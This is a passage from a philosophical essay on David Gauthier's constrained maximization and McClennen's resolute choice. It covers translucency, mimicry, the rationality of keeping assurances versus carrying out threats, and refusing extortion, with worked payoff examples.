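To compare the dispositions, Gauthier imagined a person choosing between them to maximize utility, taking everyone else's disposition as fixed. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers and people meet at random. A straightforward maximizer would seem to get 1 when meeting a constrained maximizer and 1/3 when meeting another straightforward maximizer, for an average of 2/3. A constrained maximizer would seem to get 2/3 and 1/3, for an average of 1/2.

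Gauthier rejected this argument because it assumes that constrained maximizers will cooperate with people who are going to exploit them, which they won't do if everyone's disposition is visible. A straightforward maximizer then gets 1/3 from everybody, while a constrained maximizer still averages 1/2. As McClennen puts it, the constrained maximizer gains from its opportunities to choose rather than from the choices it makes. A straightforward maximizer would gain more from the same opportunities, but other people can see this and don't offer them.

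With more than two people, defectors can sometimes benefit even when everyone knows who they are. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, gives a three-person example in which Level always defects, while Row and Column are constrained maximizers. If Row and Column cooperate, Row gets 3 despite Level's defection, compared with 2 if all three defect. Cooperating therefore meets Gauthier's conditions, and Level benefits without contributing. Row couldn't do the same, because if Row defected too, Column would expect only 1 from cooperating and would stop. Sobel (1996), in *Must Constrained Maximizers Be Uncharitable?*, adds that Gauthier's official definition doesn't require constrained maximizers to exclude people like Level. Visible dispositions therefore do less to protect cooperation in large groups than the two-person case suggests.

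### How well people must read each other

Real people are harder to read, so Gauthier also considered translucency, the condition in which others can detect a person's disposition better than by chance but not with certainty. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognize each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a straightforward maximizer will manage to exploit a constrained maximizer it meets. (These are not the p, q and r of the extortion case.)

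Everyone can expect at least u' from mutual defection, apart from constrained maximizers who fall victim to exploitation. A constrained maximizer meets another with probability r, and they cooperate with probability p, which gains it u'' − u'. It meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − r and suffers exploitation with probability q, which costs it u'. Its expected utility is therefore:

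u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

A straightforward maximizer meets a constrained maximizer with probability r and exploits it with probability q, gaining 1 − u'. Its expected utility is:

u' + rq(1 − u')

Constraint pays when the first amount is larger. Subtracting u' from both sides and dividing by rq(u'' − u') gives the condition that Esmaeili cites from Gauthier:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')]

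The first fraction on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the loss from being exploited, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer. With u'' = 2/3, u' = 1/3 and r = 1/2, the fractions are 2 and 1, so successful cooperation must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, both dispositions have an expected utility of 0.4. At p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, constrained maximizers expect 0.45 and straightforward maximizers about 0.37.

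To see how demanding this is, suppose everyone reads everyone else correctly with probability a, independently of how others read them. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other with probability a². Gauthier counts a constrained maximizer as exploited when they misread a straightforward maximizer who has read them correctly, which has probability a(1 − a). The ratio p/q is then a/(1 − a), so a ratio of 3 requires people to read others correctly 75 percent of the time.

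| Share of constrained maximizers | p/q must exceed | Accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 92% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 68% |

Gauthier's calculation leaves out the possibility that a constrained maximizer mistakes another for a straightforward maximizer and defects against it, exploiting it by accident. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this possibility to the model. With the payoffs used here, this does not change the accuracy required, even if straightforward maximizers defect against everyone.

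At 80 percent accuracy, constrained maximizers do better than straightforward maximizers only if they make up more than a third of the population, so the first few would do worse than the people around them. Gauthier accepted this. Sugden quotes him as saying that constraint wouldn't be advantageous in a world of Fooles, but that a community of mostly just people would sustain itself. In an earlier paper, Gauthier had argued that constraint must be better because constrained maximizers have some chance of cooperating and straightforward maximizers have none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) corrects this by adding that the chance must be large enough to make up for occasional exploitation.

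The policy of refusing extortion also depended on accuracy. In the earlier example, it was worthwhile only if extorters read people correctly more than five times in six. In that case, only the extorter had to read anyone, but a constrained maximizer has to be readable and also read other people. Gauthier thought it was irrational not to develop this skill.

### Reading, bluffing and mimicry

According to Sugden, Gauthier offered only informal speculation about how translucent people really are. His formula gives the required value of p/q, but it can't establish that people reach it. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* adds the requirement that everyone's skill at detecting dispositions be common knowledge. Besides recognizing a fellow cooperator, you need reason to think that they will recognize you.

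Later work in game theory builds translucency into the players' beliefs. Capraro and Halpern's *Translucent Players* (2014) takes the idea from earlier work by Halpern and Pass. A translucent player thinks that others might detect a switch in strategy, perhaps because a partner would sense their guilt, whereas game theorists usually assume that the other players would keep their strategies the same. Capraro and Halpern found that assuming translucency reproduces many patterns in how people play the Prisoner's Dilemma and several other well-studied games.

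Suppose you expect your partner to cooperate, but think that if you decided to defect, they would notice with probability d and defect too. Defecting would then be worth 1 − 2d/3 on average, and cooperating 2/3, so you should cooperate if d is above 1/2. A straightforward maximizer could follow this reasoning without changing its disposition. McClennen makes the same point about games in which players can keep revising their moves after seeing each other's. Straightforward and constrained maximizers would both cooperate in these games when doing so gets the other person to cooperate. Gauthier needs an argument for the harder case in which the partner can no longer react. Capraro and Halpern's result doesn't establish his values of p and q either, because people can believe that their guilt shows when it doesn't.

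This also leaves room for people who only look like constrained maximizers. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, and the straightforward maximizers then learn to imitate them so well that q rises to 0.5. The constrained maximizers' expected utility falls from 0.45 to 0.38, while the imitators' rises from 0.37 to 0.50. The best disposition would now be a willingness to defect while convincingly appearing to act in good faith.

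Gauthier's argument still works if good imitations are rare or hard to produce, or if people get better at spotting them. Someone who tries to seem trustworthy for years may find that the easiest way is to become trustworthy. But this depends on human psychology, and could easily be true in a small town and false between strangers who meet once. His formula allows for that, because p and q can differ from place to place. But then constraint isn't rational everywhere, so Gauthier has only partly answered the Foole.

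### When everyone is choosing a disposition

Gauthier's comparison treats everyone else's disposition as fixed. Franssen argues that it therefore suits a single rational newcomer entering a population that simply follows rules. If two rational people face each other and each is choosing a disposition, he thinks both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. Sobel worries, relatedly, that other people's dispositions may depend on one's own.

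An example with p = 0.8 and q = 0.1 shows the difficulty. These are the payoffs to you when you and one other person each choose a disposition:

| Your disposition | Other person constrained | Other person straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Straightforward | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Each person should choose constraint if they expect the other to, and otherwise remain unconstrained. Both would prefer that they both end up constrained, but utility maximization alone gives neither a reason to expect that.

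Sugden's reading of Gauthier makes this less damaging. He takes "become a constrained maximizer" as practical advice. On this reading, the advice is good for each person given how others already behave, gets better as more people take it, and makes everyone better off if everyone takes it. Sugden compares it to Schelling's advice that people who need to coordinate without talking should pick whatever option stands out.

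Sugden also connects constrained maximization to reasoning that starts from the question "What should we do?" In his example, two footballers must each go left or right at the same moment. They have a 10 percent chance of scoring if both go left, an 11 percent chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. A player who asks only what he should do, given what his teammate will do, has no decisive reason to go right, because his teammate faces the same question. A coach who addresses them together can tell them both to go right. Sugden thinks constrained maximizers treat cooperation in much the same way, as their part in a joint plan.

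The comparison explains how they might settle on a plan, but the footballers have an advantage because once each expects the other to go right, going right is also best for him individually. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a person who is sure their partner will cooperate still gains by defecting.

Other critics have asked why there should be only two dispositions to choose from. *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization* (Dean 1997) follows Gauthier in considering just two, but cites Holly Smith, David Copp and Peter Danielson as having raised problems with this simplification. Mimicry is one obvious alternative. Another is to cooperate only with people who would otherwise defect, and to exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally. Gauthier's argument requires constrained maximization to be the best disposition available, so it has to beat these alternatives as well as straightforward maximization.

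### From a good disposition to a rational act

A defender of the act-by-act view can grant that constraint is the best disposition to have and still say of cooperation, as Parfit said of the coconut, that it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it. Gauthier answered that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, the choices must be rational too. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this the Inheritance Principle. Without a principle like this, Gauthier has shown only that people have reason to become cooperators, which Parfit never denied.

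Darwall traces the disagreement to where each philosopher starts. Parfit starts with an aim, such as making one's life go as well as possible, and measures acts and dispositions against it separately, so there is no reason to expect the two verdicts to agree. Gauthier starts with an idea of what a rational person is like and judges acts by whether such a person would choose them. Darwall compares this contrast to the one in ethics between utilitarians, who judge everything by its results, and Kant, who started from the good will.

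He also finds a tension in Gauthier's position. Gauthier recommends constraint because it brings the agent more utility, which is Parfit's kind of reason. If utility is the right test for a disposition, Gauthier needs to explain why it isn't also the right test for an act.

Gauthier replied, in a passage Uzan-Milofsky quotes, that a fully rational being can "reflect on his standard of deliberation" and change it. Someone who realizes that judging each act by its utility serves them badly would stop judging acts that way. Gauthier also said that choosing a disposition was only a heuristic device for expressing the requirement that a rational disposition maximize utility. His theory therefore doesn't need anyone to actually choose a disposition. But Parfit denied that a useful standard must be a correct one, and this point gives him no new reason to accept the requirement.

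Parfit also had a more direct argument, which Dean sets out. Suppose one theory of rationality implies that people should believe a rival theory. This is no evidence for the rival, because the rival is false if the first theory is true, and the first theory's recommendation has no authority if that theory is false. Dean answers that straightforward and constrained maximization aren't rivals everywhere. They recommend the same acts in parametric choices, and choosing a policy in advance can be a parametric choice. Straightforward maximization could therefore be right about which policy to choose and wrong about what to do in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

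MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, raises a different objection. Suppose your partner moves first and has already cooperated. Your disposition to cooperate has then served its purpose. You had reason to acquire it because it would benefit you, and by the same reasoning you should now drop it, become a straightforward maximizer and defect. If acts are rational when they follow from the best disposition to have, defection is now the rational act.

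Gauthier could avoid this by making the disposition permanent. MacIntosh replies that you would then cooperate because some mechanism in you left no alternative, as if you had been hypnotized, which is hardly a free and rational choice. He prefers another interpretation, that becoming a constrained maximizer means acquiring a strong preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. Cooperating would then be voluntary and rational, but nothing would be constraining you, because you would be doing what you most wanted to do. The cooperator would have a new desire that makes keeping the commitment the best option, which is what Schwarz wanted to give the extortion victim.

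Dean tries to defend constraint without relying on the Inheritance Principle. He separates a theory's aim from the policy it tells people to follow, and argues that a policy can be correct because following it best serves the aim. One objection is that the policy should be dropped once it has worked. Dean replies that the best policy for a certain situation can't become the wrong one merely because the situation arises, since people who adopt the policy already know that their partner might move first.

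This is a good reply to anyone who already accepts that we should judge policies rather than individual acts. Defenders of the act-by-act view deny this, and they can point out that before your partner moved, your disposition could affect what they did, and now it can't. Dean replies that the advice to constrain yourself is strange only when somebody has misread somebody else, because a partner who read you perfectly would never give you the chance to exploit them. Straightforward maximization, by contrast, leaves people worse off even when nobody makes a mistake. This should trouble anyone who cares how a theory works for ideally rational agents, though someone who has been misread still has to decide what to do.

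The same reasoning applies to extortion. If refusing is the better disposition to have, the Inheritance Principle implies that it is rational to refuse even after a threat has arrived. Gauthier accepted the parallel conclusion about nuclear retaliation, but he later decided that it mattered that commitments to cooperate and commitments to resist threats leave people in different positions when the time comes to keep them. A constrained maximizer who keeps faith with another gets 2/3, which is more than the 1/3 they would have had if neither could be trusted. They sometimes lose by cooperating with a cheat, but they don't know this when they choose. The threatened victim, however, knows that their disposition has already failed to protect them and that refusing will now leave them worse off than giving in.

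## Why Gauthier came to treat promises and threats differently

In a 1984 paper, *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, Gauthier defended nuclear retaliation in much the same way as he defended cooperation. He argued that if adopting an intention maximizes expected utility, it is rational both to adopt it and to act on it. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, says such arguments challenge the central dogma of instrumental rationality, that people should always maximize their own expected utility. By Gauthier's 1984 standard, the nation in the earlier nuclear example is rational both to mean its threat and to retaliate if attacked, even though retaliating would only add to the harm.

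Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, agreed with Gauthier that someone justified in making a threat needs no separate justification for carrying it out. Kavka and Lewis treated whether making a threat is justified and whether carrying it out is justified as independent questions, and Lewis rejected Gauthier's conclusion in *Devil's Bargains*.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) still thought it rational to honor an assurance, his name for a commitment that a person has to keep after it has succeeded, such as a commitment to return help. But he no longer thought it normally rational to carry out a threat, which a person has to do only after the threat has failed.

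### The two harvests

Gauthier's example of an assurance comes from David Hume. Your crops will be ready next week and your neighbor's the week after. You would both do better harvesting together than alone, but she will help you only if she expects you to help her in return. You are about to sell your farm and retire to Florida, where nobody will know or care how you behaved, and you have no particular feelings about her. Once your crops are in, helping her is work that gains you nothing. If you decide each act separately, you won't help. She knows this, so you both harvest alone.

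Lying won't get you her help, because she is a good judge of sincerity and you are a poor deceiver. You would gain most by sincerely assuring her that you'll help and then breaking your word. That could happen if you changed your mind, but Gauthier points out that you can't plan it, because giving a sincere assurance includes intending to keep it. The best plan available to you is to give the assurance and honor it. He thinks this gives you sufficient reason to help when her crops are ready.

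Gauthier considers an objector, possibly Parfit, who thinks that returning the help isn't rational but that you should convince yourself it is. Gauthier replies that this treats actions too much like beliefs. A false belief can be useful because the standard for beliefs is truth, which doesn't depend on how anyone reasons. He denies that individual actions have a similar standard of their own. He starts from the aim that one's life go as well as possible, and calls a way of deliberating rational if using it best serves that aim. Its benefits include the opportunities it creates, such as your neighbor's help. On his view, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating would select it.

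Gauthier argues that the objector's theory makes rational deliberation self-defeating and that a better theory is available. He doesn't accuse the objector of contradiction, and his argument won't persuade someone who thinks actions have their own standard of rationality.

### Which commitments are foolish

Gauthier didn't want people to have to keep every commitment they make. Suppose you sincerely promise to meet someone tomorrow, come what may, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. If the meeting matters little to either of you, he thinks it is clearly rational to break the promise.

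Gauthier considered holding people only to commitments that it was rational to make. But suppose you offer $100 for an object when you should have known that the owner would take $50. Your offer was a mistake, so under this rule you could take the object and refuse to pay. An owner who knew that you reasoned this way wouldn't trade with you, and you wouldn't get an object you were willing to pay $100 for.

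His solution was to compare keeping a commitment with never having made one. When the time comes to keep it, you estimate two things:

- K, how well your life will go if you keep the commitment.
- N, how well it would have gone if you had made no such commitment.

If K is at least as great as N, you should keep the commitment, even if breaking it would be better still. If K is less than N, the commitment was foolish, and you should do whatever is best now. By this test you should pay the $100, because trading leaves you better off than not trading. You should also help your neighbor, because harvesting together leaves you better off than harvesting alone. But you should break the promise to meet. Sometimes honoring a foolish commitment is still best, for example because breaking it would ruin your reputation.

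Gauthier applied the same reasoning to Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone who drinks the toxin ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than having neither, so Gauthier thinks they should drink it. A person who accepts this can intend to drink it and win the money.

Gauthier supported this answer by imagining that the person could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If the donor accepted this as evidence of the person's intention to drink, it would surely be worth doing for a million dollars. Deciding to drink would achieve the same result without the unpleasant night. Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin."

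But the couch is external binding, and Kavka could agree that it would be worth using. Its usefulness doesn't show that a person who is free to pour the toxin down the sink should drink it. Gauthier's argument for drinking it depends on his claim that an act is rational if the best way of deliberating selects it.

### The farm lane

In Gauthier's example of a threat, you and your neighbor have farms on a long lane, hers beyond yours, and have always shared the work of maintaining the part you both use. She now plans to stop, expecting you to do all the work because you need the lane anyway. You threaten to let it fall into disrepair if she stops. She would rather share the work than lose the lane, but you would rather do all the work yourself than lose it.

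Suppose you make the threat sincerely and she defies it. If you carry it out, neither of you will have a usable lane. If you had never made it, you would be maintaining the lane alone, which you prefer. K is therefore less than N, so by Gauthier's test you shouldn't carry out the threat. You can work this out beforehand, so if you are rational, you can't make the threat sincerely. Gauthier admitted that this was somewhat embarrassing, because he had defended deterrence more than once.

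Gauthier originally held that if a threat failed, you should still carry it out, provided that making it was reasonable given what you knew at the time. He later objected that this ignores something you have since learned, which is that making the threat did not benefit you. You learn no such thing when an assurance succeeds. If your neighbor has helped with your harvest and is waiting for you to help with hers, your assurance has already benefited you.

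This is a real difference, but I'm not sure it should settle the matter. You knew the threat might fail and allowed for that when you decided to make it, so its failure shows that you were unlucky, not that you misjudged the odds.

### A promise that turns out badly

Bad luck can also make a promise turn out badly. Gauthier changed the harvest example so that helping your neighbor might turn out to be a heavy burden. You find out only after she has helped you.

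| What happens | You | Neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't help | 5 | 9 |
| She helps, you help, good luck (80%) | 8 | 10 |
| She helps, you help, bad luck (20%) | 0 | 10 |
| She helps, you don't | 10 | 0 |

If you promise to help whatever happens and keep your word, your expected payoff is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is better than the 5 you would get without her help. But if you are unlucky, keeping the promise leaves you with 0. K is then less than N, so helping her fails the test.

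You could instead promise to help only if your luck is good. Your neighbor would then expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is less than the 9 she gets by staying home. Only an unconditional promise will persuade her, and you can't sincerely make one. So you get 5, while someone who could make and keep that promise would average 6.4.

### The test applied to extortion

Gauthier did not work through a case of extortion, but his test can be applied to the earlier example. The victim has resolved never to pay, but an extorter has misread the victim and set up the program. Refusing now means losing 50, so K is −50. If the victim had made no commitment, it would have received the threat and paid, losing 10, so N is −10. Because K is lower than N, the victim should pay under his test.

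The victim's resolution not to pay has the structure of a threat in Gauthier's sense, even though the victim is the one under threat. The victim has to act on it only if it fails to deter the extorter, and refusing then hurts them both. Gauthier set aside the great moral difference between refusing to pay and wrecking a shared lane or bombing a city.

The drawback is the same as in the unlucky harvest. When extorters threaten every payer but only a tenth of refusers, refusers lose 5 on average and payers lose 10. A victim who follows the test can't sincerely resolve to refuse, so extorters who can read the victim's intentions will treat them as a payer.

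In Schelling's example, a kidnap victim promises silence in return for release. Once free, he is better off keeping silent than if he had never made the promise and were still captive. By Gauthier's test, he should keep his word, even to a criminal, while a family that had resolved never to pay a ransom should give in and pay.

### Policies, and their limits

The end of the paper softens this result. A threat can be part of a policy, as when a firm resolves to retaliate whenever competitors cut their prices. If a competitor cuts its prices anyway, the firm compares retaliating with never having had the policy, counting both the benefits the policy has already brought and those it still expects. Retaliating may leave the firm worse off than if it had never threatened this competitor, but better off than if it had never had the policy.

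An extortion victim could reason similarly. Suppose a policy of refusing has prevented four demands for 10 that the victim would otherwise have paid, and a fifth extorter then threatens them by mistake. If the victim refuses, their losses total 50. Without the policy, they would have paid 10 five times and also lost 50. K equals N, so the victim should refuse. If the mistaken threat came first, the victim should refuse only if they expect the policy to save them an average of 5 on at least eight later occasions.

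This differs from refusing in order to protect a reputation, because the four demands are in the past and the victim has already benefited from avoiding them, whether or not it now pays. A defender of the act-by-act view will say that the avoided demands are therefore no reason to refuse. The calculation is also hard in practice, because a victim seldom knows how many extorters considered targeting it and went elsewhere.

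Gauthier held that a rational policy can't include an apocalyptic threat, which is one that would bring utter disaster on the person who made it if carried out. However unlikely such a threat is to fail, its failure would do more harm than the whole policy could do good. The agent therefore can't deter an attack by threatening mutual destruction. The same limit applies to a victim's policy of refusing extortion. If the victim would lose 5,000 by refusing, instead of 50, refusing would be justified only if the policy had saved the victim 5,000. An extorter who knew the victim reasoned this way could try threatening something ruinous.

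Gauthier mentions resistance to threats only briefly. He suggests that the rational response to someone who makes threats may be "a policy of threat resistance", and that threats might be altogether irrational in a world of fully rational people. He would probably have approved of some policies of refusing extortion, then, but they would still need to pass his test when someone made a threat, and a resolution that covers only a single encounter fails it.

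Gauthier also conceded that his theory could prevent people from doing as well as possible. Someone might be able to avoid serious misfortune only by sincerely making an apocalyptic threat, but under his theory a rational person couldn't make one. He considered returning to his 1984 view, but that would require a person to carry out the threat while knowing it was leading to disaster. He concluded that no theory could guarantee that a person's choices would look best from every point in time.

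This weakens his case against Parfit and Kavka. He had objected that their view makes rationality an obstacle to a person's own aims, and now he had to admit that his own view sometimes does too. In a footnote he suggests that he should perhaps claim only to have minimized the problem. His theory lets people trade harvests and win the toxin money, which is a considerable advantage, but it leaves them exposed to a one-off extorter.

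### Changing what one wants

In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) argues that Gauthier's new theory permits too few commitments and doesn't secure even those. He had already objected that a disposition to cooperate stops being useful once the other person has cooperated, and he says the 1994 theory has the same "reversion problem". After your neighbor has brought in your crops, the intention that would serve you best is to leave for Florida without returning the help. If you judge intentions by how well they serve your aims, you will now adopt that one. Your neighbor can foresee this and won't help.

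Gauthier's test as he wrote it rules out leaving, because leaving is incompatible with the assurance you gave. He also told MacIntosh in correspondence that a person whose commitments lapsed like this wouldn't have the most advantageous way of deliberating. MacIntosh agrees, but doubts that a person whose aims stayed the same could keep deliberating in Gauthier's way, since keeping the commitment would no longer help them achieve those aims.

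MacIntosh's complaint that Gauthier's test permits too few commitments applies to cooperation as well as deterrence. Suppose a partner will be 80 percent likely to cooperate if you commit to cooperating afterward, whatever they do. If they cheat you anyway, you will still have to cooperate with them. This commitment has the structure of a threat, though it looks like an assurance, and Gauthier's test forbids it. MacIntosh suggests that the new theory in effect chooses commitments by avoiding the worst possible outcome, while the old one chose them by expected utility. He finds neither approach obviously superior.

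MacIntosh then tries to show that the 1994 theory contradicts itself. If a nation can avoid disaster only by intending to retaliate, its leader should take whatever steps would produce that intention, such as arranging to be brainwashed. But the intention is also irrational under the theory, which he takes to imply that the leader should not take those steps. Parfit and Lewis would reject that inference, since they think it can be rational to give oneself an irrational intention.

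MacIntosh accepts that people should always do what best serves their current desires. His own solution is that when a commitment would serve those desires, people should replace them with new ones that keeping the commitment would satisfy. For example, a leader who wants to minimize all harm would come to want to minimize harm except when carrying out a threat that had been likely to deter. The leader would then most want to retaliate. This new desire wouldn't fade after an attack, because dropping it would make retaliation less likely. The leader would hold back only if they discovered that the threat could never have made an attack less likely.

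On this proposal, an extortion victim whose resolve not to pay had a good chance of deterring the extorter would come to prefer losing 50 to paying. Schwarz's proud victim simply had different desires, whereas MacIntosh thinks rationality requires the victim's desires to change. He argues that a fully rational person wouldn't need a hypnotist or a pill to change their desires, because they would adjust automatically, much as beliefs adjust to new evidence.

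The comparison with belief seems to me to count against MacIntosh. Evidence changes a person's beliefs by indicating what is true. A large reward for believing something false doesn't change them, however much the person wants the money. The benefit of wanting to refuse seems more like the reward than the evidence, because it doesn't make refusing itself more attractive. If some agents can change their desires for the sake of such a benefit, MacIntosh's proposal would give them the benefits of both promises and threats. Those who can't would still be in the position Gauthier left them in, although MacIntosh would say the fault is theirs and not the theory's.

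### From maximizing to optimizing

Gauthier later gave up the idea that rational people maximize in the usual sense. In 2013 he returned to the project of *Morals by Agreement* in *Twenty-Five On* and published a companion paper, *Achieving Pareto-Optimality*. The latter argues that people who interact rationally should cooperate to bring about an agreed, Pareto-optimal outcome, instead of each looking for the best reply to what the others do.

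According to Hurley in *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected essays, Gauthier still held in the two papers that rational people try to bring about what they most value, and he still looked for fair terms on which they could agree to cooperate. But he dropped what he now called the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing". On this view, it is rational to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma because mutual cooperation is better for both people than mutual defection. Gauthier no longer needed to show that each act of cooperation came from a disposition that maximized the agent's utility. But a person who is sure that their partner will cooperate can still ask why they should care about what is best for the two of them together.

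Optimality is even less help to the extortion victim. Once the threat is made, both the victim and the extorter do worse if the victim refuses than if he pays, so a victim who sought only an optimal outcome would pay. According to Hurley, Gauthier also requires in his later essays that people not better themselves by making others worse off. This rules out making the threat, but it doesn't settle how the victim should respond if someone makes it anyway.

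## Resolute choice and the case for not reopening a settled question

Under Gauthier's 1994 test, people should keep a commitment only if they will end up at least as well off as if they had never made it. His ally Edward McClennen had already defended a more demanding rule, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Resolute choice means adopting the plan that is best at the outset and carrying it out even where a later departure would bring a better result. A resolute person doesn't need a bond, a lock or a hypnotist to keep to the plan, because having it is reason enough to follow it.

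McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, explains that a resolute person sticks to a plan if events unfold as expected, but may abandon it on learning something new about the outcomes. So an extortion victim that has resolved never to pay should refuse when a threat arrives. It knew from the start that an extorter might misjudge its resolve, so the threat is one of the events it planned for. But McClennen's argument for being resolute depends on the later self gaining as well as the earlier one, and a victim under threat seems only to lose by refusing.

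### Three ways through one decision tree

McClennen developed resolute choice for people whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* works through one of McClennen's examples, which uses prizes from an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Suppose someone prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but also prefers a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. Each preference sounds sensible, but expected utility theory doesn't allow both, because the second pair is the first with every chance of winning multiplied by 0.34.

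Suppose this person has to choose between going up and going down. Going down gives a 34 percent chance of $2,401 and otherwise $1. Going up gives a 66 percent chance of nothing and a 34 percent chance of reaching a second choice. That choice is between $2,400 for certain and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500.

At the start, the person prefers the plan of going up and then gambling, because overall it gives them a 33 percent chance of $2,500. But when they reach the later choice, they would rather take the certain $2,400.

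| Chooser | What they do | Prospect at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Goes up intending to gamble, then takes the $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing |
| Sophisticated | Foresees this and goes down | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Goes up and gambles as planned | 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing |

When chance events turn out the same way for both, the myopic chooser always ends up with a dollar less than the sophisticated one. Only the resolute chooser gets the prospect that all three wanted most at the start.

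McClennen explained the differences with three conditions that many theorists would like a rational person to meet:

- **Dynamic consistency:** the person's later choices match the plan they adopted, unless they have learned something new or made a mistake.
- **Separability:** at each point, the person chooses as they would if they were facing the remaining options for the first time, with no history behind them.
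- **Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence:** the person values a plan equally whether they must carry it out step by step or can fix all of it with a single choice at the start.

The myopic chooser violates dynamic consistency. The sophisticated chooser violates the coincidence condition, because they would gladly let a machine go up and gamble for them but reject the same plan if they had to carry it out themselves. The resolute chooser violates separability, because they would take the certain $2,400 over the gamble if that were the only choice they faced, but they gamble when the same choice comes up as part of their plan.

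An expected utility maximizer acting alone never faces this conflict, because the plan that looks best at the start still looks best later. The extortion victim faces it only because someone else is predicting its choice. In *Connections* (1990), a chapter of the same book, McClennen described resolute choice as the answer to "a very specific problem", that of agents who don't evaluate options in the standard way. The 1993 paper applied it to dealings between people.

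### How both selves can gain

McClennen treats a person's earlier and later selves as if they were two people with different interests. He took this idea from the economist Menahem Yaari, who noticed that such selves can end up like players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with an outcome worse for both than one they could have reached together. For example, a sophisticated chooser might pay somebody else to carry out the plan. Both selves would rather have kept the fee, as a resolute chooser does. External binding also reduces people's freedom and flexibility. Ulysses, tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, would have been helpless in a mutiny.

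The philosopher Adrian Piper illustrates the argument with the example of Irene in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*. Irene wants to diet but expects to give up, so she considers having her dentist wire her jaw shut.

| | Sticks to the diet | Has her jaw wired shut | Abandons the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene now | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene later | 3 | 1 | 5 |

If Irene can't trust herself, she will have her jaw wired, and her two selves will get payoffs of 4 and 1. If she can be resolute, they will get 5 and 3. The later Irene would prefer to abandon the diet, but if she were going to do that, the earlier Irene would have had her jaw wired.

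McClennen thinks decision theorists should find this argument familiar. They tell people to be sophisticated rather than myopic because sophisticated choosers do better. By the same standard, people should be resolute if they can, because resolute choosers do better still.

He makes a similar argument about two people, using an example with the same structure as Gauthier's harvest example. A can settle for an outcome worth 3 to each person or begin a joint project with B. If B then does her part, A can complete the project, which gives each of them 4, or exploit B, which gives A 5 and B only 1. If A decides act by act, B won't cooperate and A has to settle for 3, but a resolute A whom B trusts gets 4.

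Even when both selves would gain from being resolute, they may disagree about which resolute plan to follow. In *Resolute Choice in interaction*, Lotito finds games in which two outcomes would both be better for everyone than the outcome of sophisticated choice. McClennen's criterion doesn't determine which of the two to pick, and Lotito suggests that the selves would have to reach some sort of bargain.

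### Whether a threatened victim gains

How far this argument covers extortion depends on what the victim would have done if it hadn't been resolute. Suppose, as before, that extorters threaten every payer and a tenth of refusers. Suppose too that the victim can buy a bond for 2 that makes refusing its best option. A sophisticated victim buys the bond and expects to lose 7, which is 2 for the bond plus an expected 5 from the one-in-ten chance of losing 50. A resolute victim refuses without a bond and expects to lose only 5. If a threat comes, the sophisticated victim loses 52 and the resolute one loses 50. Resoluteness therefore saves 2 whether or not anyone makes a threat, just as it saves Irene a trip to the dentist.

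If no bond is available, a sophisticated victim receives a threat and pays, losing 10. Being resolute is still better from the earlier self's point of view, because it cuts the expected loss from 10 to 5. Nine times out of ten the later self is better off too, since nobody threatens it. But the only later self with a decision to make is the one under threat, and being resolute means it loses 50 instead of 10.

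McClennen acknowledged that a resolute person might simply "tyrannize over her own later selves", and he limited his argument to cases where the selves cooperate. A victim who refuses a one-off threat, and never had a bond to fall back on, seems to fall outside those cases. His argument therefore supports refusing when refusal replaces a more expensive form of external binding, but it doesn't give the threatened self a reason to refuse when the alternative was to pay.

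Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, proposes a procedure that offers an easy way to measure the difficulty. Each later self can veto any plan that would leave it worse off than its best available option by more than a fixed amount, and the earliest self then picks the best remaining plan. The later Irene gives up 2 by sticking to her diet, so she accepts the plan if her limit is 2 or more. The threatened victim would need a limit of at least 40. Jaffray also says it isn't obvious that a self should care about what happens in parts of the decision tree it can no longer reach. All the benefits of the victim's refusal are in those parts.

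### The defense of separability

The economist Peter Hammond gave the best-known defense of separability. He derived the main axioms of expected utility theory from the principle that people should judge acts only by their consequences. Etchart-Vincent (2002) restates his result in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*. If people consider only the consequences still ahead of them and combine probabilities in the usual way, they can be sure of following their plans only if they satisfy the independence axiom. This axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third option not change which one someone prefers. The person with the $2,400 and the $2,500 violates it.

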